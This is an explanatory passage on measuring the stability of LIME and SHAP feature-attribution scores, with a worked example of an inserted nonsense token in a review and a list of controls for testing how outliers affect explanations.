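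$$d(p_i, p_j) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_i, p_j)}{\int \max(p_i, p_j)}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features for which all neighbouring features are at least 0.9 apart.

For two bell-shaped (normal) distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages that differ by $\Delta$, the distance is

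$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. To reach 0.9, the averages must be about 2.67 standard deviations apart.

Suppose 50 runs on the review with the string give these average scores, ignoring the sign, each with a standard deviation of 0.03:

| Rank | Word | Average score | Distance to the next word |
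|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "wonderful" | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | "xqzvt" | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 3 | "film" | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 4 | "was" | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 5 | "the" | 0.01 | – |

The ranking is 2-stable, because the scores of "wonderful" and "xqzvt" are clearly separated but those of "xqzvt" and "film" are not. The string still doesn't reliably come second, since "film" scores higher than it in about 12% of runs if the errors are independent. Conti and colleagues also describe a version for groups of features. It ignores the order within the group and only requires a distance of at least 0.9 between each selected feature and each feature left out. In the example, only "wonderful" on its own would pass. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, using 2.6 times as many would separate the string from "film" too.

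The same distance could compare one word's scores between two texts, although Conti and colleagues did not use it that way. If the average score of "wonderful" fell from 0.45 in the clean review to 0.33 in the review with the string, the distance would be 0.98, so the change would clearly exceed the noise. If the average score of "film" fell from 0.11 to 0.08, the distance would be only 0.55.

Conti and colleagues tested the framework only on tabular data, such as medical measurements and mobile phone specifications. SHAP was usually more stable than LIME, and on two of the four datasets it gave practically the same scores every time. The results for Yelp reviews show that this does not hold for long texts. Conti and colleagues also point out that a method can be perfectly stable and completely unfaithful, for example if it always returns the same arbitrary scores.

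### Subtracting the noise from an outlier's effect

Suppose the importance scores for a text correlate at 0.80 before and after a study adds an outlier, which is 0.20 below a perfect correlation. If two runs of the explanation method on the unchanged text correlate at only 0.85, sampling noise accounts for 0.15 of that drop and the outlier for at most 0.05.

Statisticians have a standard correction for such noise. If the random errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, the Pearson correlation without noise is

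$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r(x, x')}{\sqrt{r(x, x)\; r(x', x')}}$$

where $r(x, x')$ is the correlation between the two texts, and $r(x, x)$ and $r(x', x')$ are the correlations between reruns on each. If reruns on both texts correlate at 0.85, the result is 0.80/0.85 = 0.94. If reruns on the text with the outlier correlate at only 0.75, the result is 1.00. In that case, the outlier has made the sampling noisier without changing the average explanation, which a study that reran only the clean text would not notice.

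A sound test of outliers therefore needs several controls:

- **Reruns on both texts.** They should use the same number of samples as the main comparison. If they disagree strongly, the number is too low. *S-LIME* (2021) describes a way to increase it automatically until the explanation is stable.
- **Matched samples.** Removing the same ordinary words from both versions of the text lets much of the random error cancel out.
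- **Exact scores for short texts.** "The film was wonderful xqzvt" has only 32 combinations of words, so a program can run them all and calculate the Shapley values without sampling.
- **A neutral insertion.** If adding "today" in the same place changes the scores as much as "xqzvt" does, the cause is probably the insertion itself rather than the unusual token.
- **A direct check of the model.** The study should report the output for both texts and the effect of removing each shared word. If these effects stay the same while the scores change, the method becomes the main suspect. Redundant words can hide a real change from this check, so some tests should use models trained to rely on a known token.
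- **Several training runs.** One classifier is enough to explain that classifier's own predictions, but a general claim about an explanation method should hold for models trained with different random seeds.
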